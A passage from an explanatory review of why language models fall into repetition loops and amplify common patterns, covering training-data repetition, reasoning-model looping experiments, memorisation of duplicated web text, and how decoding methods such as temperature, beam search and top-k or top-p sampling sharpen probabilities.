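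The dropout experiment is better evidence of a cause than the shards are, because the training texts were the same in every condition. Worse prediction alone does not explain the result either, since the OpenWebText2 model had by far the highest perplexity under ordinary training and also looped the most. But the experiment varied what a model could learn from repetition while the amount of repetition in the text stayed fixed. It shows that a model needs to learn to reuse visible words before it loops heavily. The method may even teach a model to avoid repetition. It blocks only words that recur, so the words left visible are disproportionately ones that don't, and a model could learn that a visible word is unlikely to return.

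### Larger and newer models

Li and colleagues tested whether increasing model size solves the repetition problem, using OPT, a family of base models with up to 66 billion parameters. Under greedy decoding, rep-2 fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters, then only slowly, and was still high at 66 billion.

They also trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on three sets of instructions and responses. The first was Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The second was the sample of 50,000 Wikitext-103 texts, rewritten as requests to continue a passage, and the third combined the two. The models then continued Wikitext-103 test passages by greedy decoding.

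| Further training | Rep-2 of that data | Rep-2 of output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.79% | – |
| Alpaca | 5.54% | 15.08% | 2.7 |
| Alpaca and Wikitext-103 | 9.67% | 41.63% | 4.3 |
| Wikitext-103 | 10.31% | 54.10% | 5.2 |

Models again repeat themselves more when their training data contains more repetition, and Li and colleagues suggest that chatbots seldom loop partly because their instruction data contains little repetition. The ratios are much smaller than those for GPT-2, mostly because the denominators differ. Dividing the repetition rate of the model trained on Wikitext-103 by the 3.56% in the human row would give a factor of 15.

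The ratios are also not true amplification factors. Llama 2 had already been pretrained on a vast corpus, and its rep-2 was 47.79% before it was trained on any of the three datasets. Training on the Wikitext-103 sample raised that by only 6 points, so most of the model's repetition did not come from the sample. Training on Alpaca lowered it by 33 points, but Alpaca differs from Wikipedia prose in many ways besides its rep-2 score, including its topics and format. Three datasets are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

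Recent models still loop occasionally, even when sampled. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, tested instruction-tuned models at default settings. When prompted for prose, Qwen3-4B looped in none of its outputs and Llama-3.1-8B in 7%. When prompted for structured output such as data records, they looped in 21% and 16% respectively. These percentages cannot be converted into a rep-2 factor, because they measure how many outputs looped, but they suggest that looping now depends strongly on the type of text.

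### Rival explanations

Earlier researchers had blamed repetition on the structure of language, the training objective or the tendency of loops to strengthen themselves, and had proposed remedies that worked to some degree. Li and colleagues argue that these remedies all penalize repetition in the training data. To test this, they applied two of the remedies only to repeated words, and compared the results with those from applying them to equally large random selections of words. The table shows the results on Wikitext-103, where ordinary training gave a rep-2 of 47.05%.

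| Remedy | Words affected | Share of training words | Rep-2 of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging high-inflow pairs | All such pairs | 31.1% | 41.91% |
| Merging high-inflow pairs | Only repeated pairs | 8.1% | 43.62% |
| Merging high-inflow pairs | Random pairs | 8.1% | 52.41% |
| ScaleGrad | All earlier words | 100% | 12.49% |
| ScaleGrad | Only repeated words | 19.0% | 17.53% |
| ScaleGrad | Random words | 19.0% | 22.97% |

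**High-inflow words.** Fu and colleagues trace repetition to language itself. They start with a simplified model that predicts each word only from the one before it. The inflow of a word is the sum, over every word in the vocabulary, of the probability that the word comes next:

inflow(*j*) = Σ *P*(*j* follows *i*), summed over all words *i*

If "the" follows "of", "in" and "on" with probabilities of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.35, those three words alone contribute 0.9 to its inflow. Many routes lead back to a word like this, and each return is a chance to start the same path again. To measure the danger, Fu and colleagues define the average repetition probability

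*R* = Σ tr(*B*^(2*k*)) ÷ *m*^*k*, summed over *k* = 1, 2, 3, …

where *B* is the table of next-word probabilities, *m* is the average number of words that can follow a given word, and tr(*B*^(2*k*)) adds up the probabilities of being back at the starting word after 2*k* steps. Under greedy decoding, each word has a single successor, so *m* is 1 and the sum can grow without limit.

They then derive an upper limit on *R* that rises with inflow, and conclude that high inflow, not high frequency, causes repetition. The mathematics doesn't prove this, because a higher limit permits more repetition without requiring it. Their remedy merges pairs in which one word very often follows the other, such as "involved in", into single tokens. In free writing, it reduced the share of repeated n-grams to 15.6%, compared with 19.5% for nucleus sampling. Human raters scored the two methods almost equally on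 repetition, with averages of 3.40 and 3.38.

Li and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with this one (Zihao Fu), found that 26% of high-inflow pairs were repeated within their passage. Merging only the repeated pairs achieved two thirds of the reduction in repetition that full merging did, with about a quarter of the words, while merging random high-inflow pairs increased repetition. This supports their reading, but full merging lowered repetition by only 5 points out of 47, and they report no margins of error. They also don't explain why random merging should raise repetition by as much.

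**The training objective.** Welleck and colleagues put the blame on the cross-entropy loss, also called the likelihood objective. It fits the whole distribution of next tokens and pays little attention to which token ranks first, although greedy decoding uses only that token. It also trains a model on single predictions that follow human text, so nothing corrects the errors that build up once the model is continuing its own writing. Their alternative, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty for every token *c* that has already occurred in the passage and is not the true next token:

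−α Σ log(1 − *p*(*c*))

where α sets the strength of the penalty. A second version penalizes repeated n-grams in text that the model itself has generated.

Li and colleagues tested only the first version, which reduced rep-2 from 47.05% to 36.77% without raising perplexity. Su and colleagues used both versions together on their own GPT-2, and rep-2 under greedy decoding fell from 69.21% to 24.12%. Li and colleagues' comparison therefore understates how much changing the training objective can reduce repetition.

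Li and colleagues ran the ablation on ScaleGrad, a related method that changes the size of the training adjustments so that a model favours words not yet in the passage. They consider the random selection much less effective than the repeated words. But it cut rep-2 by more than half, to 22.97%, and achieved 70% of the full method's reduction, compared with 85% for the repeated words. The random selection includes only about a fifth of the repeated words, so most of ScaleGrad's benefit seems to come from discouraging the reuse of earlier words in general, with a smaller gain from singling out the repeated ones.

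They extend the argument, without testing it, to the method of Su and colleagues, who attribute loops to a model's internal representations of different tokens being too similar. Su and colleagues trained a model to keep these representations apart, but this training alone lowered greedy rep-2 only from 69.21% to 67.36%. Adding a decoding rule that penalizes candidates resembling earlier tokens lowered it to 3.93%, the human level. Because the improvement depends so much on the decoding rule, it is hard to explain the method as a penalty on repetition in the training data.

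Li and colleagues have a better argument against blaming the training objective alone. Repetition dropout keeps the usual loss and still removes most of the looping. But the two explanations are compatible. Copying from the context lowers the loss on human text, so a model trained on that loss learns to copy, and greedy decoding turns the copying into loops.

Other researchers had observed self-reinforcement, in which a phrase becomes more probable each time it appears in the text so far. Li and colleagues consider this another by-product of learning from repetitive text. They point out that even in human writing, words related to a text's subject are generally more probable on their second appearance than on their first. They also note that the example texts from a model trained with repetition dropout do not fall into endless loops. They ran ablations for the other two explanations but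 not for this one. They did try DITTO, which trains a model on artificially repeated sentences and penalizes further repeats, but it only reduced rep-2 to 44.24%. Even if self-reinforcement originates in the data, it could still keep a loop going during generation.

### Models trained on the same text

If training text determined how much a model repeats itself, models trained on the same corpus should repeat themselves to a similar degree. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) tested this on models that other developers had already trained. Li and colleagues had acknowledged that architecture and size might also matter and that nobody had measured their effects.

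The test gives the model two random tokens and takes its most probable next token, then repeats this with the latest two tokens until the sequence settles. Some sequences end with the model repeating a single token forever, such as a line break. Vera Zúñiga ran 96 starts for each of 17 models and recorded the share that got stuck in this way. A model counted as a "funnel" if at least 30% of its starts got stuck and at least 30% ended at the same token. Eight of the 17 models were funnels.

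Seven of the models had been trained on the Pile and fell into two groups of similar size.

| Model | Approximate parameters | Share of starts that got stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million | 45.8% |
| RWKV | 430 million | 1.0% |
| Mamba | 370 million | 1.0% |
| Pythia | 160 million | 43.2% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 5.2% |
| RWKV | 169 million | 0.0% |
| Mamba | 130 million | 0.0% |

RWKV and Mamba differ from Pythia in architecture, but GPT-Neo is a transformer like Pythia and comes from the same laboratory. Size does not explain the split. All four Pythia models tested, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, were funnels, while none of the three GPT-Neo models, from 125 million to 2.7 billion, were. In six of the seven models, the most common endpoint was the line break. Sequences from the two larger GPT-Neo models reached it in 54% and 59% of starts, more often than those from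 some Pythia models, but almost never stayed there. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the corpus may determine where the sequences go, while something else about a model determines whether they get stuck there.

Vera Zúñiga also compared two versions of the 410-million-parameter Pythia, one trained on the Pile and one on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Both were funnels, at 45.8% and 42.7%. The comparison is weak evidence for or against the training-data explanation. The reduced corpus was so much smaller that the model trained on it went through it about one and a half times, which brought back some of the repetition. Removing duplicate documents also mainly reduces repetition across texts, whereas Li and colleagues studied repetition within a text.

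The census gives clearer evidence on high-inflow words. In 12 of the 13 models where the comparison was possible, the usual endpoint ranked in the top tenth of tokens by inflow. But common tokens tend to have high inflow, so Vera Zúñiga compared each endpoint with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency. Among these, the median endpoint ranked at the 32nd percentile for inflow, below the 50th expected by chance. This contradicts the claim that inflow matters more than frequency, and is consistent with Li and colleagues' decision to demote it.

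The census is much weaker as a challenge to Li and colleagues. It is observational, as Vera Zúñiga stresses, so it cannot refute an experiment that changed the training and measured the result. The models also differed in their training schedules and other details besides their architecture, and Pythia was the only family of funnels among those trained on the Pile. The most serious problem is that the share of stuck starts is a different measure from rep-n. The test generates no ordinary text and gives the model only two tokens of context, while Li and colleagues used 32-token prompts and let their models draw on all the preceding text. When Vera Zúñiga widened the window to 16 tokens, the share fell to zero in four of six models, and a nine-token prompt could move a model from one class to another. Vera Zúñiga did not run a direct test, which would give Pythia and GPT-Neo the same prompts,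 decode greedily and compare the rep-2 scores.

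## What training does to the frequencies of patterns

Greedy decoding can turn a slight preference into an endless loop, but the preference comes from training. A model at the minimum of its training loss gives each pattern the same total probability that the pattern has in the corpus, but it can assign that probability in the wrong contexts. Suppose half the recipes in a corpus end with "serve hot" and half with "serve cold", depending on the dish. A model that can't tell the dishes apart has the lowest loss if it gives each ending a probability of 0.5 in every recipe. Both endings then have the right overall frequency, but the model gives a dish the wrong ending half the time.

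### How an easy choice overtakes a hard one

Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, sometimes repeat one passage until they run out of space. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trace this partly to the same kind of misplaced probability.

Their Proposition 3.1 describes a learner that has to choose between an easy action, such as restating a known fact, and *n* hard ones, such as writing the next step of a proof. An action can be many tokens long. In every context, the easy action appears in the training text with probability *p*, and otherwise the one hard action that is correct there appears. Each hard action is correct in an equal share of the contexts, and the learner cannot tell the contexts apart.

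The learner must therefore use the same probabilities everywhere: *q*₀ for the easy action and *q*₁ to *q*ₙ for the hard ones. Its average loss is

−*p* log *q*₀ − ((1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) Σ log *q*ᵢ, summed over the *n* hard actions

Raising *q*₀ slightly lowers the loss at a rate of *p*/*q*₀, and raising *q*ᵢ lowers it at a rate of (1 − *p*)/(*n* *q*ᵢ). At the minimum these rates are equal, because otherwise the learner could gain by moving probability from one action to another. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the only solution is

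*q*₀ = *p* and *q*ᵢ = (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*

If the easy action has a probability of 30% and there are five hard ones, each hard action gets 14%. In the training text, the correct hard action had a probability of 70% in its own context, five times as high. The easy action's probability is still 30%, but it is now the most likely choice. Sampling from these probabilities picks the easy action 30% of the time, an amplification factor of 1, while greedy decoding picks it every time, a factor of 3.3.

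The easy action is the most likely choice whenever *n* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. When *p* is 30%, three indistinguishable alternatives are enough, and when *p* is 10%, ten are. So even an action that is rare in the training text can become the most likely choice if there are enough alternatives that the learner can't tell apart. The proposition assumes that the learner can't distinguish the hard actions at all, but Pipis and colleagues expect a weaker version of the effect when it can partly distinguish them.

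### The star-graph experiment

To test this, Pipis and colleagues adapted a path-finding task on a star-shaped graph, in which several paths lead out from a central junction. To reach the goal, a walk must go from a start node to the junction and then follow the one path that ends at the goal. Each training text lists the graph's connections, names the start and the goal, and then records a walk. At every node, the walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The jump and the steps along a path are easy to learn, but at the junction the model has to work out which path leads to the goal.

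The model was a transformer with 85 million parameters, trained on 2 million such texts. Under greedy decoding, a perfect learner would walk straight to the goal. With five paths of four steps each, the trained model instead went back and forth between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in only 5.48% of tests, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. When the paths were only two steps long, the same kind of model learned the correct turn and did not loop. The training walks had the same 30% chance of a jump in both cases, so the difference is explained by how hard the correct turn was to learn, not by the pattern's frequency in the data.

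Smaller models looped even on the short paths. In a version with more possible node names, the 12-layer model never jumped back from the junction under greedy decoding, while a 2-layer model did so an average of 10.35 times per walk and a 1-layer model 52.96 times.

The small models also gave the jump too much probability, which the proposition does not predict. Pipis and colleagues averaged each model's probability of a jump from the junction over each walk, and then over walks. The result was 0.532 for the 1-layer model, 0.356 for the 2-layer model and 0.286 for the 12-layer model, or 1.8, 1.2 and 0.95 times the 0.3 in the training text. Large models trained on the longer paths also gave the jump too much probability early on, with averages of 0.372 and 0.430 in two versions of the task after 1,000 of 100,000 training steps.

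This excess is compatible with the argument for frequency matching, because a model early in training is still far from the minimum of its loss. The measurements also come from the models' own greedy walks, which can contain many more jumps in a row than the training walks, and a low training loss guarantees little about such unfamiliar contexts. Pipis and colleagues suspect that models learn common, simple actions first, but leave a thorough analysis to later work. All figures given here for the graph experiments come from a corrected version of the paper, because a programming error affected the original ones.

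Sampling prevents most of the looping but does not teach the model the correct turn. In a version where the training walks sometimes tried wrong paths, the model's sampled walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. If jumps are the same share of moves for both, the model's walks contain about 2.7 times as many jumps on average. A pattern's factor can therefore be 1 when measured per thousand words and much higher when measured per document.

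A very small amount of looping text in the training data can make a model loop more. Pipis and colleagues replaced one training walk in a thousand with an endless loop between the start and the junction. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns to the start rose from 6.16 to 33.52, because the model assigned the loop a higher probability the longer it continued.

### Small errors that persist

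Loops also arose when nothing was hard to learn. In another version of the task, each training walk followed one of the five paths, picked at random, to its end, then returned to the start and repeated this if it had not reached the goal. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2 at the junction. The trained model's probabilities were about 0.05 above or below this, but it tended to favour the same paths each time it returned. Under greedy decoding, it therefore kept retrying the same one or two paths. The most visited path in a walk received 11.84 visits on average, and only 44.43% of walks reached the goal.

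The model's top choice stayed the same between consecutive visits to the junction in 80.46% of cases, compared with about 20% if the errors had been independent. Its second choice, which greedy decoding never takes, also stayed the same in 60.29% of cases, so the preferences must partly come from something in the model other than imitation of its own previous choice.

When the program sampled at a temperature of 1 instead, the model's walks averaged 29.56 tokens and the perfect learner's averaged 29.92. The model had nearly matched the frequencies in its data, and only greedy decoding exposed the remaining errors. A small change to the training text also prevented the loops. Pipis and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the probability of each path already tried and divided the amount subtracted among the untried paths. A model trained on these walks never retried a path under greedy decoding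 and always reached the goal.

The two mechanisms can combine. In a graph with ten paths, the training walk took the correct path with probability 0.5 and divided the other 0.5 equally among four wrong ones. Suppose the model can't tell the paths apart until it has tried one and failed. It can then recognize that path as one of the four wrong ones, which each have a probability of 0.125 in the training text. The other nine paths share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each, so the path that just failed is now the most likely choice. The trained model showed this behaviour. Under greedy decoding, it visited the path it chose most often 16.89 times on average and reached the goal in 15% of walks.

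### Looping in reasoning models

Pipis and colleagues also tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They collected 20 responses per problem at each temperature and counted a response as looping if some 30-gram appeared in it at least 20 times. The table gives the results under greedy decoding for two families of models, using both this definition of looping and a looser one.

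| Model | 30-gram, 20 times | 10-gram, 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 76% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 7B | 49% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 32B | 37% | 47% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 59% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 37% |
| QwQ-32B (teacher of OpenThinker3) | 4% | 16% |

Larger models looped less in both families. The OpenThinker3 models are also distilled, meaning that developers trained them on text written by a larger model, QwQ-32B. A distilled model that had learned QwQ-32B's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than QwQ-32B does. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped 7.5 times as often, so it must have learned those probabilities imperfectly.

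That ratio compares the student with its teacher's greedy output instead of with the text the student learned from, so it is not quite an amplification factor. It also falls to 3.7 under the 10-gram definition of a loop, although some of the additional cases this definition counts are probably harmless, since mathematical working often reuses expressions. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but the students' responses were still longer than the teacher's.

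Looping was also more common on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest third of the problems and 13% of those to the easiest third. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then kept repeating that they were about to present it.

Pipis and colleagues took one response in which OpenThinker3-1.5B had got stuck, cut it off where the final loop began, and had the student and the teacher each continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a useful insight into the problem, compared with one of the student's. This fits the idea that hard steps lose probability to easy ones. But the researchers had chosen a point where the student was already failing, and in a second response both models continued the loop under greedy decoding. The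 graph experiments show that the mechanisms can cause loops, but it is unclear how much of the looping in real models they account for.

### Rare sentences and common words

Three older studies, all of small models by today's standards, looked more generally at what happens to common and rare text.

The true probability of an English sentence is unknown, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, created an artificial language in which they could calculate it. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated the sentences it generated as the language. They then trained new models on a million of these sentences and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones for another 500,000. The error for a sentence *x* was

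error(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) under the new model − log *p*(*x*) under the language

A negative error means that the new model underestimates the sentence.

The new models underestimated the probability of most sentences, especially rare ones. Some underestimation is unavoidable because, for sentences drawn from the language, the average error can never be positive and is zero only if the model is perfect. But the models did not compensate by overestimating the most common sentences. To find the missing probability, LeBrun and colleagues damaged each test sentence up to 30 times by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. After a few changes, the model began to overestimate the probability of the damaged sentence. It had shifted probability to nonsense from unusual but well-formed sentences, such as one about a pond full of Diet Coke.

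Training on 30 million sentences reduced the errors, but the improvement levelled off. The errors were larger when the language was less varied. LeBrun and colleagues conclude that models spread probability too evenly, which is the opposite of amplifying common patterns. This agrees with the finding that base models drift towards too much variety when sampled. But an artificial language made by a GPT-2 model is probably less structured than a real one, and the study measured whole sentences instead of the phrases within them.

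Language models predict too much repetition early in training. Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, trained a small GPT-2 on 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text for 100 passes. At first, the model's top-ranked next token had already occurred in the passage about 90% of the time, even when the context was human text. This share fell as training continued, but the model was still predicting far more repeats than people write when its loss on unseen text reached its minimum. A developer who stopped training at that point, as is common, would keep the excess. Further training brought repetition in the generated text closer to the human level, but by then the model had overfitted and its continuations no longer suited their prompts.

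Guan and Huang read the initial 90% as a preference for copying, but it may partly reflect token frequency. A model that had learned only which tokens are common would rank "the" or a comma first almost everywhere, and in a long passage those tokens have nearly always appeared already. The figure also counts only top-ranked tokens, so it does not measure the total probability the model assigned to repeated tokens.

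One remedy was to train a model further while penalizing it for the false repeats that an early version had predicted. Under greedy decoding, the share of tokens that had already occurred among the previous 16 fell from 41.23% to 23.29%, compared with 17.38% in human text. Because the method discourages repetition directly, this drop does not prove that the early preference for repetition causes the later loops.

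A further experiment by Guan and Huang supports Li and colleagues' link between repetition in training text and repetition in output. It used three training sets of 20,000 texts each. Models trained on ordinary Wikipedia passages fell into loops in 60.42% of greedy continuations. The rate was 96.04% with texts made of 30 unrelated sentences, and 1.67% with unrelated sentences chosen so that neighbouring ones shared almost no words. The contrast is large, although the last set must have been very unnatural, since even "the" could hardly recur within five sentences.

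The tendency to favour common words has a longer history in machine translation. *Lost in Translation* (Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Way, 2019) compared the output of three kinds of translation system with human translations of the same sentences. Two were neural, a transformer and an older recurrent network, and the third was a statistical system that assembles translations from stored phrases. The training data came from the proceedings of the European Parliament, with about 1.5 million sentence pairs for each of two language pairs. A word counted as frequent if its frequency in the human translations was above average. The table shows how many distinct French words became more common, became less common or vanished in the test translations.

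| System | Frequent words: more / less common | Rare words: more / less common | Rare words that vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2,997 / 2,264 | 12,537 / 17,430 | 53,709 |
| Recurrent network | 2,917 / 2,335 | 10,653 / 15,400 | 57,623 |
| Statistical | 2,652 / 2,610 | 20,587 / 26,949 | 36,140 |

Among frequent words, more gained frequency than lost it in all three systems, and in the transformer's output their total gains exceeded their losses by 24%. For example, human translators most often translated "picture" into Spanish as "imagen", but they also used "foto", "visión" and other words. All the systems used "imagen" even more often, and the rarest alternatives disappeared.

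The transformer's French test output was less varied than the human translations, with 2.6 distinct words per 1,000 words against 5.7. But the number of vanished words overstates this loss, because even a second human translator would have missed many words that the first used only once. The neural systems were also at a disadvantage, because they worked with whole words instead of word pieces and wrote a placeholder for words they did not know.

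Vanmassenhove and colleagues attribute the loss to systems overgeneralizing from their training data. But the systems also searched for the most probable translation of each sentence, which favours common words even when the probabilities are right, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. The study is therefore good evidence that finished translations amplify common words, but weak evidence that training causes this.

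### Passages that occur many times

Web pages often contain copied text, so the same advertisement or licence notice can appear thousands of times in a corpus. Training does substantially change the relative frequencies of these passages.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) counted how often each 100-character sequence occurred in a model's training corpus. They then generated a large amount of text without a prompt and estimated how often each sequence would appear in an output as large as the corpus. A model that matched these frequencies would produce a sequence with ten copies in the corpus ten times as often as a sequence with one. The models they tested, which had between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters, produced it about 1,000 times as often.

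If the relation is a power law, the expected number of appearances is proportional to *d*^*k*, where *d* is the number of copies in the corpus. Ten times as many copies gives 1,000 times as many appearances, so 10^*k* = 1,000 and *k* is 3. Doubling the number of copies would then multiply the appearances by eight. This exponent is only a rough summary because it comes from one rounded comparison.

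The amplification is relative, however. Even heavily duplicated passages appeared far less often in the output than in the corpus, so their amplification factors were below 1. Suppose a model produces a single-copy passage 0.0001 times in an output as large as the corpus. It would then produce a ten-copy passage 0.1 times. The amplification factors are 0.0001 for the first and 0.1/10 = 0.01 for the second. The model underproduces both passages, but the duplicated passage's factor is a hundred times larger.

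The rise may be steep because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A 100-character passage has perhaps 25 tokens, so it becomes about 1,000 times as probable if each token becomes 32% more probable on average (1.32^25 ≈ 1,000). Modest learning on each token can therefore make the model reproduce the whole passage exactly far more often.

Kandpal and colleagues found the same steep relation between duplication and copying for passages of different lengths and for several sampling methods, although methods that favour likely tokens produced more copies overall. At every level of duplication, a model with 345 million parameters reproduced more of its training text than a model with 117 million that was trained in nearly the same way. Going through the corpus twice as many times roughly tripled the copying, also at every level.

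Doubling the passes through the corpus and doubling the copies of a passage both double the number of times the model sees that passage. But doubling the passes triples the passage's appearances in the model's output, while the power law implies that doubling the copies would multiply them by eight. The number of exposures therefore can't be the whole explanation. Passages with many copies may also be easier to learn. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that much of the nearly duplicated text from the web was computer-generated, with only names, dates or places changed.

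### Removing the copies

Retraining a model without the duplicates is a better test of cause and effect. Lee and colleagues did this with C4, a public corpus of web pages. C4 contained one 61-word passage about wedding decorations 61,036 times, even though its creators had already removed many duplicates. The researchers made two cleaner versions: one without documents that nearly matched another document, and one without repeated passages of at least 50 tokens. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version and on the original, and had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table shows the share of generated tokens that belonged to a 50-token run copied exactly from the training data.

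| Training corpus | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Exact duplicate passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Removing duplicates reduced copying by a factor of 6 to 14. The second pass increased copying for the cleaned versions, as expected from Kandpal and colleagues' results, but reduced it for the original. Since 7.18% of the tokens in the original corpus belonged to duplicated passages of this length, the figure of 1.926% also confirms that the model underproduced such passages as a group, generating them at most 0.27 times as often as they appeared in the corpus.

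Kandpal and colleagues later generated a million texts with the original model and a million with the one trained without exact duplicates. The original model's texts contained 1,427,212 different 400-character runs copied from the training data, while the other model's contained 68,090, a 21-fold reduction.

The models trained on cleaner text predicted new text at least as well, and in some cases their perplexity was up to 10% lower. Passages repeated across web pages therefore seem to teach a model little beyond their wording, unlike the words repeated within a text, which Li and colleagues hid during training.

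Chatbots still reproduce existing text in ordinary use. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 on everyday tasks such as writing a tutorial or a book review. Between 7% and 15% of the models' text consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that already existed online. Human writing on comparable tasks contained fewer such strings. The models' share was over 27% for encyclopedia-style articles and much lower for creative writing.

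These percentages cannot be compared with those for C4, because 50-character matches are much shorter than 50-token matches and include many stock phrases. The models' training data is also secret, so Aerni and colleagues searched a large collection of web text instead. They did find signs of memorization beyond common phrasing. When they asked models for news articles about real events, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before a model's training cutoff as for later ones.

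### When paraphrases act as copies

Removing exact duplicates leaves translations and paraphrases in place. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, found that as models become more capable, these increasingly affect training as exact copies would. They computed how training on each of 1,000 web texts would adjust a model's parameters, and did the same for altered versions, including translations into Chinese, French and German. In weak models, the adjustments for a text and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English texts, but in more capable models they were clearly more alike.

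The researchers express the consequence as an effective number of training documents:

*n*_eff = *n* ÷ [1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1) ÷ *K*]

Here *n* is the number of documents, *K* is the number of different meanings among them, and *ρ* measures how much the adjustments depend on meaning rather than wording, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, if 10 million documents express 1 million different meanings, a weak model with a *ρ* of 0.1 learns as if it had 5 million independent documents, while a stronger model with a *ρ* of 0.5 learns as if it had 1.7 million.

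Large corpora also contain more near-copies than one would expect from small samples. In a collection of 192 million educational web pages, the similarity between each page and its closest match rose predictably as the sample grew, then much faster once the sample exceeded about 10 million pages. In a corpus written entirely by language models, the faster rise began at a tenth of that size.

If paraphrases act as copies, the steep relation between copies and output might hold not only for exact wording but also for ideas that many documents express in different words. A capable model would then favour widespread ideas out of proportion to their frequency. This is speculative, because Kazdan and colleagues measured parameter adjustments and losses, not how often models generate a given idea. Their training experiments also used exact copies in place of paraphrases, and the models had at most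 344 million parameters.

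## How the choice of the next word sharpens a preference

A decoding method is a rule for picking each token from a model's probabilities. Most decoding methods favour tokens that are already probable, so they can amplify a pattern even when the model's probabilities match the training data exactly.

### The temperature formula

Temperature raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

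*p*ᵢ(*T*) = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) ÷ Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*), summed over all tokens *j*

At *T* = 0.5, for example, the formula squares the probabilities, which shrinks small ones proportionally more than large ones. As *T* approaches 0, the most probable token's probability approaches 1, and sampling approaches greedy decoding.

The learner that could not tell five hard steps apart gave the easy step a probability of 30% and each hard step 14%. If each step is a single token, temperature changes these probabilities as follows.

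| Temperature | Easy step | Each hard step | Factor for the easy step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 15% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 37% | 13% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 3.0 |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 3.3 |

Sampling at temperature *T* also raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/*T*. The easy step starts out 2.1 times as probable as any one hard step, and at *T* = 0.5 it is 4.6 times as probable. The options keep the same order of probability at any temperature above 0.

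### How small preferences compound

Suppose a phrase has five tokens, and at each position the phrase's token has a 60% probability and one alternative has 40%. Plain sampling produces the whole phrase 0.6⁵ = 7.8% of the time. At *T* = 0.7, each token's probability rises to 64%, and the phrase appears 10.8% of the time. The amplification factor is 1.07 for each token but 1.07⁵ = 1.4 for the phrase. For a 20-token sentence with the same odds at every position, it would be 3.7.

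Greedy decoding always produces the five-token phrase, multiplying its frequency by 12.9. If one of its tokens had a probability of 40% instead of 60%, the phrase would be almost as common, but greedy decoding would never produce it. The tenfold repetition that Li and colleagues reported also came from greedy decoding.

### Beam search, top-k and top-p

Greedy decoding chooses one token at a time, so it can miss a more probable text that starts with a less probable token. Beam search keeps several partial texts, and the number it keeps is called the beam width. At each step it extends all of them, multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each one, and keeps the most probable.

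Suppose the next word is "red" with a probability of 0.6 or "blue" with a probability of 0.4. Any of ten nouns can follow "red", each with a probability of 0.1, but only "whale" can follow "blue". Greedy decoding picks "red" and produces a two-word phrase with a probability of 0.06. Beam search with a width of 2 keeps both first words and finds "blue whale", which has a probability of 0.4. It produces this phrase every time, 2.5 times as often as sampling from the model would. Beam search therefore tends to favour fixed expressions, even ones that begin with a less likely word. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned beam search.

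Two other methods sample at random but first set the probabilities of the least probable tokens to zero. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Both then divide the probability of each token they keep by the sum of those probabilities, which raises them all by the same factor.

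With *p* = 0.95, top-p sampling multiplies the probability of each token it keeps by at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Over a five-token phrase, that compounds to at most 1.3. Top-k sampling has no such limit. If the 40 most probable tokens have only half the total probability, top-k with *k* = 40 doubles the probability of each and removes all other tokens. Holtzman and colleagues point out that a fixed *k* suits few contexts. A small *k* removes good words when hundreds would fit, while a large *k* keeps bad words and makes them more probable when only a few would fit.

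A low temperature makes rare continuations rarer, and top-k and top-p can make them impossible. Developers accept this because a model also gives some probability to thousands of tokens that do not fit. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that removing tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token could occur in real text. The threshold also removes some correct words, because an unusual but correct word can have as low a probability as a mistake.

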